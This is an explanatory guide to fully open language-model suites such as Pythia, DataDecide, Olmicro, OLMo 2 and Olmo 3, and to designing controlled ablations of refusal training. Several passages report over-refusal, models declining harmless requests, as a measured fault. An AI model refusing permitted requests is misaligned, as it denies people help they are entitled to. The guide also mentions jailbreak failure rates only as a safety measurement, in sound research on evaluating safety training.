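# Fully open model suites for controlled experiments on AI safety training

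## What fully open model suites are and why safety researchers use them

A fully open model suite is a language model, or family of related models, whose developer publishes the training data, code and recipe, along with the final weights and a series of checkpoints. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's outputs; a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point in training. Most developers publish much less. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such suite, from the Allen Institute for AI, and names Marin and Apertus as others. Safety researchers use these suites for controlled experiments, in which they change one part of the training, such as the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, repeat the rest unchanged, and measure the difference.

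Safety researchers need controlled experiments because finished models differ in too many ways at once. Suppose model A declines 70 of 100 harmful requests and model B declines 90. Model B's safety training might explain the gap, but model B is also larger, learned from different text, started from a different base model (the model before it is trained to act as an assistant) and scores higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Any of these differences could explain some or all of the gap. Model B may also just refuse more requests of every kind. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, a fault known as over-refusal.

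### How far safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how much scores on safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and put all 12 on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differ most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation among them. Each model's value on this combination is its capabilities score, which ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct down to −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat. They also ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the ranking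 by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with general capability at that level is about as distinct from it as one capability benchmark is from another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low.

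| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | A language-model judge likes its conversation | 78.7% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat refusal training | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | It does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
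| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

A developer who trains a bigger model without doing any new safety work can therefore expect better results on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench. The authors call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and they judged around half of the benchmarks open to it. Safety scores on WMDP tend to get worse as models become more capable, because more capable models know more, including dangerous information. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 may rank as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 is incapable of producing a weapon design.

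The jailbreak row is the relevant one for models A and B, but its low correlations don't show that refusal scores are safe to compare across models. With only 26 models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 39% in either direction to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and two of the three jailbreak correlations fall short of that. Eight of the 26 models are also sizes of a single family, Qwen-1.5, so the sample has fewer than 26 independent cases. Even a well-measured weak link to capability would only make capability a less likely explanation for a difference in refusal scores. The difference could still come from the training text, the base model or anything else the developers did differently.

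Later results are similar. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The overall findings held for models from both before and after October 2024. The researchers also found benchmarks that supposedly measure the same safety concept, such as refusal, often rank models quite differently, so model B might outscore model A on one refusal benchmark but not on another.

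### Adjusting for capability

The obvious fix is to control for capability statistically. A researcher plots refusal rate against capabilities score for many models, fits a line, and checks whether model B refuses more than the line predicts for a model of its ability. Desai and colleagues leave a version of this, removing the first principal component from every benchmark, to future work. The analysis is worth doing because it takes few resources, works on commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, and exposes claimed safety gains that are no bigger than the model's general improvement would predict.

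It still does not show that safety training put model B above the line. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), which treats research on large models as a problem of causal inference, gives the main reason that researchers can adjust for a confound only if they have observed it. A confound is a difference between the models, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Developers often keep the mixture of their training data private, so an analyst cannot adjust for it.

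König and colleagues offer an example from outside safety. Newer models need far less computation than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. Over the same years, architectures improved and developers steered their training data towards the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the two changes by studying finished models alone. No amount of such data can show that they have accounted for every confound, so they have to assume it.

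Safety training can itself change how capable a model is, for instance by making it decline test questions, in which case adjusting for capability removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. The same safety data may also work well in one model family and badly in another, so that an average over families describes neither. Small samples make these problems worse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found a near-zero correlation across all its models between completing few harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, but the correlation was unstable in small subsets.

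The base model is a particular concern because it affects so much else. Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat it as a common confounder of benchmark results and stress the need to control for it. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which looked at why 105 language models so often give the same one-word answers, calls its comparisons between training stages correlational. It proposes training one open base model with and without the synthetic examples under suspicion.

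### Holding the base model fixed

In a safety version of that test, researchers train one base model into an assistant twice, with the same settings and data except that only one run includes the safety examples. They call this an ablation and each condition an arm. Both arms start from the same weights, so size, architecture and pretraining text cannot explain a difference between them. If their refusal rates differ by more than the random variation between training runs, the change in the data caused the difference.

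König and colleagues agree that a controlled run of this kind identifies a causal effect, but it leaves uncertain whether the effect holds in larger models or under other training settings. Researchers can rarely afford to experiment on the largest models, so they use smaller ones, and no number of small runs can establish that a large model would respond the same way. König and colleagues also cite cases in which conclusions about the best training data changed when other training settings did. Comparing public models has roughly the opposite weakness, since it provides evidence from full-scale models but nobody can be sure what caused the differences between them.

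Ren and colleagues examined the Brier score, which grades how well a model's stated confidence matches its record of right and wrong answers. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so differences in Brier score between models mostly reflect differences in accuracy. A purer measure of calibration had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. Ren and colleagues grant, however, that the Brier score may isolate calibration well enough when a researcher compares two calibration techniques on a single model.

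They are nonetheless sceptical of "hold the model constant" as a rule for the field. They argue that such norms have been weak in practice, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers feel pressure to raise the score by any means, including by making models more capable, and later papers quietly drop the control. They would prefer benchmarks with the control built in. This worry seems right for leaderboards. It does not count against an experiment in which both arms shared a base model, though it is a good reason for readers to check that they did.

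### The stages of training

Current language models are trained in several stages, each on a different kind of data, so what "the same base model" refers to depends on the stage at which the experimenter intervenes.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model reads text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage, mostly from common sources such as crawled web pages, plus a large collection of scientific PDFs. Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, more selective dataset. For Olmo 3, the developers chose 100 billion tokens to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. A further short phase taught the model to handle long documents.

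The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from that base model, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

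Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts, token by token. Developers most often introduce safety examples at this stage, pairing harmful requests with refusals. Many also add harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, to limit over-refusal.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes next. It uses two responses to each prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model towards the first and away from the second. A safety pair might consist of a refusal and a response that complies. Lambert points out that preference methods work on the whole response and also show the model what to avoid, whereas SFT only gives it something to copy. An early and popular use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older preference method, was to make models harmless as well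 as helpful.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses prompts paired with a way to check the answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program, without example responses to imitate. The model writes its own attempts, and training reinforces those that pass. It is harder for a program to check whether a refusal was appropriate, so safety data fit less naturally into this stage, although Ettinger and colleagues extended the method beyond mathematics and code to general chat.

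The boundaries between these training stages are not strict. A developer can take a safety measure long before post-training, for example by filtering documents about weapons out of the pretraining text. Developers also commonly add post-training material to earlier stages. Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. A base model trained this way has already been trained on assistant-style answers, possibly including refusals.

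### What each kind of release permits

An open-weight model has public final weights, but its training data or full recipe is not public. Some open-weight releases include only the finished assistant. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B, the closest rival to their own model, has no public base model. Researchers can measure how often such an assistant refuses, study its internals and train it further, but they cannot determine what its safety training changed because they have no earlier copy to compare it with.

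Adding safety data to a finished assistant is a different experiment from leaving that data out of its original training, and the two can give different results. König and colleagues describe an example from privacy research. Many studies try to measure how much a model memorises in pretraining by fine-tuning a finished model on the same documents several times. Pretraining typically uses each document only once, and repetition increases memorisation, so these studies overestimate the leakage.

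Other open-weight releases include the base model, as Llama 3.1 did. That is enough for an ablation of post-training, since a researcher can assemble an SFT and DPO recipe and compare the results of running it with and without the safety examples. But the researcher still doesn't know what data the base model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues describe how this affected research on RLVR, most of which used open-weight base models. If the undisclosed mid-training data contained the test questions, rewarding a model at random could work as well as rewarding it for right answers, and experimenters could not tell what their method had contributed. Similarly, the "without safety data" arm of a safety ablation may start from a base model that learned to refuse during mid-training. The comparison between the arms is still valid, but it then measures the effect of adding more safety data to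 a model that had already been trained on some.

A fully open suite lets researchers search the training data and run experiments that weights alone do not allow. They can follow a behaviour through the checkpoints to see at which stage of training it appears. They can also start a fork, a new run that continues from a released checkpoint with changed data, or change the pretraining text and train again from the beginning.

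Cost limits which stages of training most researchers can change. Ettinger and colleagues report that training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine, including several runs of each post-training stage to find good settings. Most experimenters therefore change the post-training, start from a late checkpoint or use a smaller model. For those who want to change the earlier stages on a modest budget, the Olmo 3 release includes smaller samples of its data, with 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training.

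## Choosing a suite: what each one releases

The right suite depends mostly on what the experimenter wants to change. A study of pretraining text needs models small enough to train from scratch, preferably several that differ only in their training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. A study of refusal examples needs a capable base model and a working post-training recipe, but hundreds of pretraining checkpoints are of little use to it. No published suite serves both purposes well, and several lack something that a safety experiment needs.

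### Small suites for pretraining experiments

Pythia is the oldest suite still in wide use. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained its 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. There are eight sizes, each trained on two versions of the same public text, one of them without duplicate documents. All the models processed their training text in the same order. The developers published 154 checkpoints for each model: one from before training, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. They also published tools that rebuild the exact sequence of training batches, so a researcher can find out what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint and what text came next.

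Few developers released anything comparable at the time. *OLMo* (2024) notes that Mixtral 8x7B came with weights and a brief report, and that Falcon's developers released only part of the pretraining data. It calls Pythia and BLOOM the most open models then available.

Pythia's main weakness is that its models are not very capable. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the largest one scores around chance on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens of context. *Olmicro* (2026) adds that this model solves fewer than 5% of GSM8K problems and that the suite covers a single stage of training. As with GPT-2, a Pythia model may give few harmful answers only because it is unable to give them. Pythia is better suited to questions that don't require a competent assistant, such as at what point a model memorises a passage.

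Each Pythia model also comes from a single training run. PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025, adds nine runs with new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Researchers can use these runs to check whether a result from one small Pythia model is due to its seed, but they have no such runs for the larger models.

DataDecide, from Ai2, varies the data as well as the seed. It has 25 data recipes, which differ in their sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing. For each recipe, Ai2 trained three 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, plus smaller models. The three differ only in their seed, which sets both the initial weights and the data order, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the two using only the released models.

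Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave all 75 of DataDecide's 1B base models the same safety post-training, twice each, and recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Failure rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models with the same data but different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 between models that differed in both seed and data recipe. A researcher with one pretraining run per recipe could easily have credited the data with differences that came mostly from the pretraining seed.

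DataDecide has two limits for experiments on safety training. Its models are small, and Chang and colleagues had to discard responses that merely repeated themselves or echoed the prompt. Its recipes vary general properties of a corpus, such as how strictly web pages are filtered, and none isolates a safety measure. Studying the effect of removing text about weapons, for example, requires new training runs or models trained for that purpose, such as those from the Deep Ignorance study.

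### Olmicro

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia. It consists of five base models with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 pretrained each model, mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens, and then trained it on another 100 billion to extend its context to 64,000 tokens. Ai2 published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across the three stages, mostly 1,000 steps apart. The largest model averages 56.5 on OlmoBaseEval, a set of tests covering knowledge, reading, mathematics and code. SmolLM3 3B, a model of similar size from Hugging Face, averages 56.7 after training on more than twice as many tokens.

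Olmicro is convenient for forking training runs. *Olmicro* lists optimizer states in the release. These are running statistics that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights, and a resumed run departs from the original without them. Ai2 also kept the training stages separate. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, falls to zero at the end of each stage, and the next stage loads the weights into a fresh optimizer. A researcher can likewise load any pretraining checkpoint into a fresh optimizer and begin mid-training from it. Olmo 3's developers carried the optimizer state from one stage to the next, so forking Olmo 3 at a stage boundary takes more care.

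Larger Olmicro models were also trained on more text, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Ai2 used 2,000 pretraining tokens per parameter, not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary, so the total grows from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. If the largest model resists jailbreaks better than the smallest after identical post-training, the cause could be its size or the fact that it was pretrained on twelve times as much text. Mid-training also makes up 16% of the smallest model's training text but only 2% of the largest model's, so a behavior learned in mid-training could seem to weaken as models get larger.

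A researcher could compare all five models after 423 billion tokens, but by then the smallest has finished pretraining, with its learning rate at zero, while the largest is less than a tenth of the way through. Running mid-training from each of those checkpoints would bring every learning rate down to zero, but would require four new runs. Pythia instead trained every size on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Models of different sizes cannot match on both total tokens and tokens per parameter, so an experimenter must choose which to hold fixed.

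Olmicro has two other limits for safety work. First, four of every five layers use a recurrent design, Gated DeltaNet, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a standard transformer can draw on every earlier token directly. Findings about the model's internals may therefore not apply to standard transformers, although recent Qwen models use similar hybrids. Second, Ai2 released only base models. It reports post-training experiments in which the 2.7B model reached 77.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but it did not release the resulting models or the post-training code. Researchers studying refusals therefore need a post-training recipe from another source.

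### Suites with post-training

Ai2 built Tülu 3 on the base models of Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not published, so only the post-training is fully open. Ai2 released the data and code for SFT, DPO and RLVR, and a separate model after each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists these models for the 8B version.

Tülu 3's safety examples enter during SFT and come from three public datasets, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. These are separate parts of the mixture, so they are easy to remove or replace. Chang and colleagues removed them and added the same number of rows from other public safety datasets. They also found prompts from popular jailbreak benchmarks in the training data and had to drop those prompts from their tests, so anyone who uses the recipe needs to check for the same overlap.

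With OLMo 2, a researcher can apply nearly the same recipe to base models whose pretraining data are public. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens respectively, and release the data for every stage from pretraining to RLVR. The family also has a 1B model, and its model card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, lists the same pretraining and mid-training datasets. Pretraining checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, and a supplementary release, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, has more frequent ones from the beginning of the 1B run. Fewer post-training checkpoints were released. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used all of those available for the 7B assistant, six intermediate checkpoints and the final model.

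OLMo 2's developers ran mid-training several times with the data in different random orders and averaged the resulting weights, using three runs for the 7B model and four each for the 13B and 32B models. The final base model therefore doesn't come from any single training run, and a behaviour might shift when the weights are averaged, without any new data. Like Olmo 3's, OLMo 2's mid-training data includes instruction data, in this case 17 billion tokens from the FLAN dataset.

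Olmo 3 has the most varied post-training of the Ai2 suites. Ettinger and colleagues made three kinds of model from its 7B and 32B base models. The Instruct models give short, direct answers, and the Think models write out their reasoning before answering. The developers trained the RL-Zero models, at 7B only, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO first. This makes RL-Zero the natural starting point for testing what reinforcement learning does on its own. The developers published four RL-Zero datasets, covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with a series of checkpoints for each.

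Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, added a 32B Instruct model, a Think model with a longer reinforcement learning run, and improved RL-Zero models for code and mathematics. It did not include a new base model. The 32B Instruct and Think models share a base model, but their recipes differ at every stage of post-training, so a gap in refusal rate between them could have many causes. Other language models, some of them closed, generated much of the post-training data, which complicates any ablation on these recipes.

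Neither OLMo 2 nor Olmo 3 includes repeated pretraining runs at the same size. A researcher can repeat post-training from one base model, but cannot tell from the release whether a second base model pretrained on the same data would respond to that post-training in the same way.

### Other suites that qualify

K2-Horizon extends the range of sizes much further, with six models from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, launched it on 3 September 2026. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), an Emirati news agency report, reported that the release included the training data. The next day, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted that the promised data were still missing.

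Availability had improved by November. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) lists pretraining data, logs, code and checkpoints from every training stage. *Jais 3* (2026), which adapts the models to Arabic, reused K2-Horizon's mid-training data, though it describes the release as containing "data or data recipes". A recipe for generating synthetic text will not reproduce the same text, and about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic. Experimenters should therefore check that the files they need have been released before designing a study around them.

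K2-Horizon's advantage is that four of its models were trained with the same recipe on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Since *Jais 3* gives smaller budgets for the 0.9B and 375B models, the four must be the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models. The 36B model activates only 4 billion parameters per token, so it is more useful for studying sparse activation than for extending a trend across model sizes.

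SmolLM3 is also fully open, as are Apertus and Marin, the two that Ettinger and colleagues named. Hugging Face published SmolLM3's data mixture, training settings and intermediate checkpoints. The Swiss developers of Apertus released checkpoints, training code and data preparation scripts, and Marin, a project that began at Stanford, runs its training experiments in public. None of the three offers a series of small models of increasing size or repeated runs with different seeds, and Apertus and Marin start at around 8 billion parameters, so pretraining experiments take a lot of compute. They are most useful for replicating results from other suites. If removing a set of refusal examples has the same effect on Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, the result is less likely to depend on something specific to Ai2's pretraining.

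The table summarises the main suites. "Seeds" means the number of pretraining runs with the same size and data.

| Suite | Sizes | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Seeds | Stages released | Safety data | Licence | Experiments it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, with PolyPythias | 70M–12B; extra seeds at 14M–410M | About 300B at every size | 154 per model | 1; 10 up to 410M | Pretraining | None | Apache 2.0 | Timing, memorisation, scale with data fixed |
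| DataDecide | Up to 1B | 100B at 1B | Over 30,000 in total | 3 per recipe | Pretraining | None | Apache 2.0 | Effects of pretraining data, measured against seed variation |
| Olmicro | 275M–2.7B | 623B–5.27T, rising with size | 1,707 in total | 1 | Pretraining, mid-training, long context | None | Apache 2.0 | Timing, forks, small pretraining reruns |
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1's; data closed | One per post-training stage | 1 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | In SFT | Llama 3.1 licence for weights | Post-training ablations |
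| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | About 4T–6.6T | Every 1,000 steps or fewer | 1 | All | In SFT | Apache 2.0 where possible | Post-training ablations, timing, forks |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7B, 32B | Up to about 6T | Throughout base training and after each post-training stage | 1 | All, in three branches | In SFT | Apache 2.0 | Post-training ablations, reasoning models, reinforcement learning without SFT |
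| K2-Horizon | 0.9B–375B | 5T–22T | From every stage | 1 | All | Unconfirmed | Apache 2.0 for models and code | Scale from 3.7B to 32B with data fixed |

### What reruns cost

The cost of a pretraining run depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations, which Walsh and colleagues estimate with the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens. An H100 processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed, would take about 420 hours to train a DataDecide model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for Olmo 3, that is a little over $800. An experiment with two arms and three seeds per arm would cost about $5,000.

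The same calculation for OLMo 2 7B gives roughly 120,000 processor-hours, or $240,000, for a single arm. These figures are somewhat low. For Olmo 3 32B, the formula gives at most 790,000 processor-hours of pretraining, but the base model took about 1.15 million, including later stages and any lost cluster time.

*Olmicro* gives estimates for all three stages of training on one machine with eight B300 processors, which are newer and faster than the H100:

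- 275M: 1 day
- 450M: 2.8 days
- 810M: 8.8 days
- 1.4B: 28 days
- 2.7B: 103 days

The estimates assume the processors run at half their rated speed. Ai2 gives similar figures of about a day to pretrain the smallest model and about a week on 16 machines to pretrain the largest. A laboratory with one such machine could train six copies of the 275M model within a week, but six copies of the 2.7B model would take about 20 months.

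The budget has to cover training both the unchanged arm and the changed one. Chang and colleagues found it risky to save money by training only the changed arm and comparing it with the released model. On their own hardware, they retrained one DataDecide model twice from identical starting weights, with the same seed, code and data. The retrained models matched the original on which jailbreaks worked barely more than models trained from different seeds match each other. For Ai2's larger models, *All-in-one for researchers*, the institute's guide to its training software, points to public versions of the scripts behind the official runs, which can be the starting point for both arms.

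Continuing to train an existing model takes far less compute. *Trénování jazykových modelů na evropském superpočítači LUMI*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, describes 237 runs by one researcher who wanted to know how models learn about invented names and brands. He took Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and trained each further on corpora of 1 billion tokens, which differed only in the kind of text that mentioned the new names. He ran every condition six times with the data in different orders. By the same approximation, a run on the largest of these models takes about 12 hours on one H100. The 65,967 synthetic documents for the whole project cost $141 to generate, and a pilot with half a million tokens took about ten minutes per run on a laptop. Because Pythia's data are public, he could take the surrounding text from the original corpus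 and check that it did not already contain the new names.

The cost of post-training falls between these extremes and depends heavily on whether it includes reinforcement learning. Extending the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B took 21 days on 224 processors, or about $226,000 at the same hourly price. Most safety ablations can stop before reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues ran SFT and DPO on their 1B models and left out OLMo 2's two reinforcement learning stages, which add no safety data.

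### Which suite for which question

DataDecide is the best starting point for a question about pretraining data, because its 75 finished 1B models may already contain the comparison. If they don't, researchers can add a new filter to one of its recipes, with at least as many seeds per arm as the original. The smaller Olmicro sizes are a better base when the behaviour being studied needs a longer context or a mid-training stage. When it needs a competent assistant, most laboratories can't do a full rerun, so the realistic option is to fork from a late checkpoint of OLMo 2 or Olmo 3.

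Experiments on post-training need a base model with known pretraining data and a post-training recipe that already works. OLMo 2 1B is small enough for many repeated runs, and Olmo 3 7B gives results closer to those for current assistants. Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1 8B is a good second test because it shows whether an effect also appears on another developer's base model, but it is a poor first choice because Llama's pretraining data are closed.

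The best suite for studying when a behaviour appears depends on the training stage in which it is likely to emerge. Pythia and the early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints give the finest detail at the start of pretraining. Olmicro and Olmo 3 cover the later stages of base training, when instruction-like text first enters the data. Refusals mostly develop after base training. Ai2 saved models after each post-training stage of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so researchers can at least identify which stage produced the refusals.

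Studying the effect of scale requires models of several sizes trained on the same text. Pythia provides these for small and rather weak models, and K2-Horizon for models from 3.7 to 32 billion parameters. In Olmicro, a line through the four smaller models predicts the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points, but training length grows with model size, so the trend doesn't separate their effects. The small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models have public weights but are unsuitable because their developers trained them partly to imitate larger models, so a difference between sizes may come from the model being imitated.

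## Designing the comparison and deciding how many training runs it needs

The simplest experiment on a suite has two arms: a control arm, which follows the suite's own recipe, and a changed arm, which follows the same recipe with one alteration. The effect of the alteration is the difference between their average scores:

effect = mean safety score of the changed arm − mean safety score of the control arm

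The safety score could be the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful prompts. If control models refuse 60% of the prompts on average and models trained without the safety examples refuse 45%, the effect of leaving out the examples is −15 percentage points.

Each mean is an average over training runs as well as over prompts. Two runs on identical data produce models with different refusal rates, so the effect of the data is the difference between the average refusal rates of the models each recipe produces. Training one model per arm gives an estimate of that difference, but no way to tell how much chance affected it.

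### Matching the arms

Deleting the safety examples to make the changed arm also shortens its training. The SFT mixture for OLMo 2 1B has 866,138 examples, of which Chang and colleagues count 110,800 from the three safety datasets. With Ai2's settings, training goes through the data twice in batches of 128, so deleting those examples cuts the run from about 13,500 steps to 11,800. Either the missing safety data or the 13% cut in training could then explain a difference between the arms. Replacing the safety examples with the same number of neutral ones, meaning ordinary requests with helpful answers, keeps the length equal. The neutral examples should cover roughly the same mix of subjects as the rest of the data, so that the changed arm doesn't also get extra practice at, say, mathematics.

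Equal numbers of examples can still produce unequal amounts of training. Ai2's SFT recipe sums the loss over all response tokens in a batch, so a long worked solution moves the weights more than a one-sentence refusal. The replacement responses should therefore be about as long as the ones they replace. Researchers should also search the replacements for stray refusals, since a few hundred would put a small amount of safety data in the "no safety data" arm.

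Chang and colleagues swapped in different safety data for some of their models, matching both the number of examples and the number of refusals of harmful prompts. On the main pretraining recipe, the share of jailbreak prompts that the models failed to refuse fell from 49% to 25%. This compares two sets of safety data, so it doesn't show how the models would behave with none. It also doesn't show which property of the new data was responsible for the drop. For instance, Tülu 3's examples include 10,087 refusals of harmless requests, while the replacements include none.

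The arms should also share software and hardware as far as possible. Partway through their project, Chang and colleagues switched to a faster way of dividing SFT among processors. They retrained twelve models under the new setting to see whether the switch mattered, and refusal rates moved by at most 2.23 points on any source of prompts. That difference is small, but it would matter to a researcher looking for a 3-point effect if all the control models were trained before the switch and all the changed models after it. Chang and colleagues kept each of their main comparisons within one setting.

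*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2 1B, compares a control that starts from a mid-training checkpoint released by Ai2 with a treated model that starts from one the researchers trained themselves. Using a released checkpoint for only one arm leaves many details to match. The researchers converted both checkpoints with the same script, gave them the same tokenizer files, and fixed the exact version of the post-training code. Even so, the configurations of the two sets of mid-training checkpoints specified different attention software.

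Both arms need a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) as well as a test of refusal on harmful ones. If the changed arm's refusal rate is 15 percentage points lower on both, the safety data had been making the model more cautious about everything rather than teaching it to recognise harm. Both arms also need a capability test, because a model that has become worse at following instructions may fail to help with a harmful request without refusing it.

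It helps to take these measurements after each stage of post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) continued pretraining one model separately on 500 million tokens from each of several corpora, such as web text, mathematics or safety documents, then gave every branch identical SFT and DPO. One branch could finish with a higher refusal rate than another because it refused more after SFT or because it lost less refusal in DPO. To distinguish these, the study computes each branch's erosion, the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after DPO. If the changed pretraining data made SFT less effective, a developer would need to fix SFT. If the branches refused equally often after SFT but one lost more refusal in DPO, adding refusals to SFT may not help.

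### Reproducing the released model first

Before changing anything, the experimenter should train the control arm and compare it with the developer's published model. A mismatch usually comes from an undocumented setting or a wrong starting file, and that error would affect every later run.

OLMo 2 1B contains one such trap. Chang and colleagues downloaded the base model from the location on its model card, applied Ai2's SFT and DPO, and compared the result with Ai2's released DPO model. Refusal rates agreed to within 3 points on all seven sources of prompts. But prompt by prompt, the two models' failure rates correlated at only 0.811, against 0.933 between two of the researchers' own runs that differed only in their post-training seed. The weights showed that this was because Ai2 had started SFT from a different checkpoint in the same repository, labeled "stage2-ingredient3". Starting from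 that checkpoint raised the correlation to 0.949, slightly above the 0.922 between the researchers' own runs. The control in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* starts from identical weight files.

Comparing overall refusal rates would not have caught this mistake. The model trained from the wrong starting point agreed with Ai2's model on all seven sources, whereas the one trained from the right starting point agreed on six and differed by 5.2 points on the seventh. The researchers' two post-training seeds differed by 5.6 points on that same source, so their 3-point tolerance was stricter than their own training could meet. To find the source of the remaining gap, they ran DPO from Ai2's released SFT model, and the result matched Ai2's DPO model to within 1 point on every source. The gap had therefore come mostly from small differences in SFT. Anyone reproducing a suite can likewise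 run the pipeline twice to measure how much it varies, set the tolerance accordingly, and compare individual prompts as well as averages. If the full pipeline doesn't match, they can start each stage from the developer's own checkpoint.

A reproduction can also score lower than the released model because the released model was a lucky run. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that SFT performance varied noticeably with the seed and that the developers released the best single run at each size. An average rerun of that recipe will probably score a little lower on the benchmarks used to choose the run. If the released model were the control, this gap would be counted as part of the effect, which is another reason not to use it.

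### Fixing the predictions

Researchers running refusal experiments can choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results, because they have many prompt sets, several automated judges that decide whether a response is a refusal, and a score after each training stage. With enough combinations, some will show an effect by chance. Researchers can guard against this by writing down, before training, which score is the main one, what they expect, how many runs they will do and how large an effect would matter.

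The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that two of ten pretraining runs at 410 million parameters had unusual final accuracy, and that the same two had sudden spikes in training loss. If one run in five fails this way, a comparison with a single run per arm has about a 36% chance of including at least one failed run. Experimenters can reasonably exclude a run whose loss spiked, provided that the rule depends only on the loss and applies to both arms. If they decide whether to exclude it after seeing its refusal rate, they can steer the result by choosing which runs to keep.

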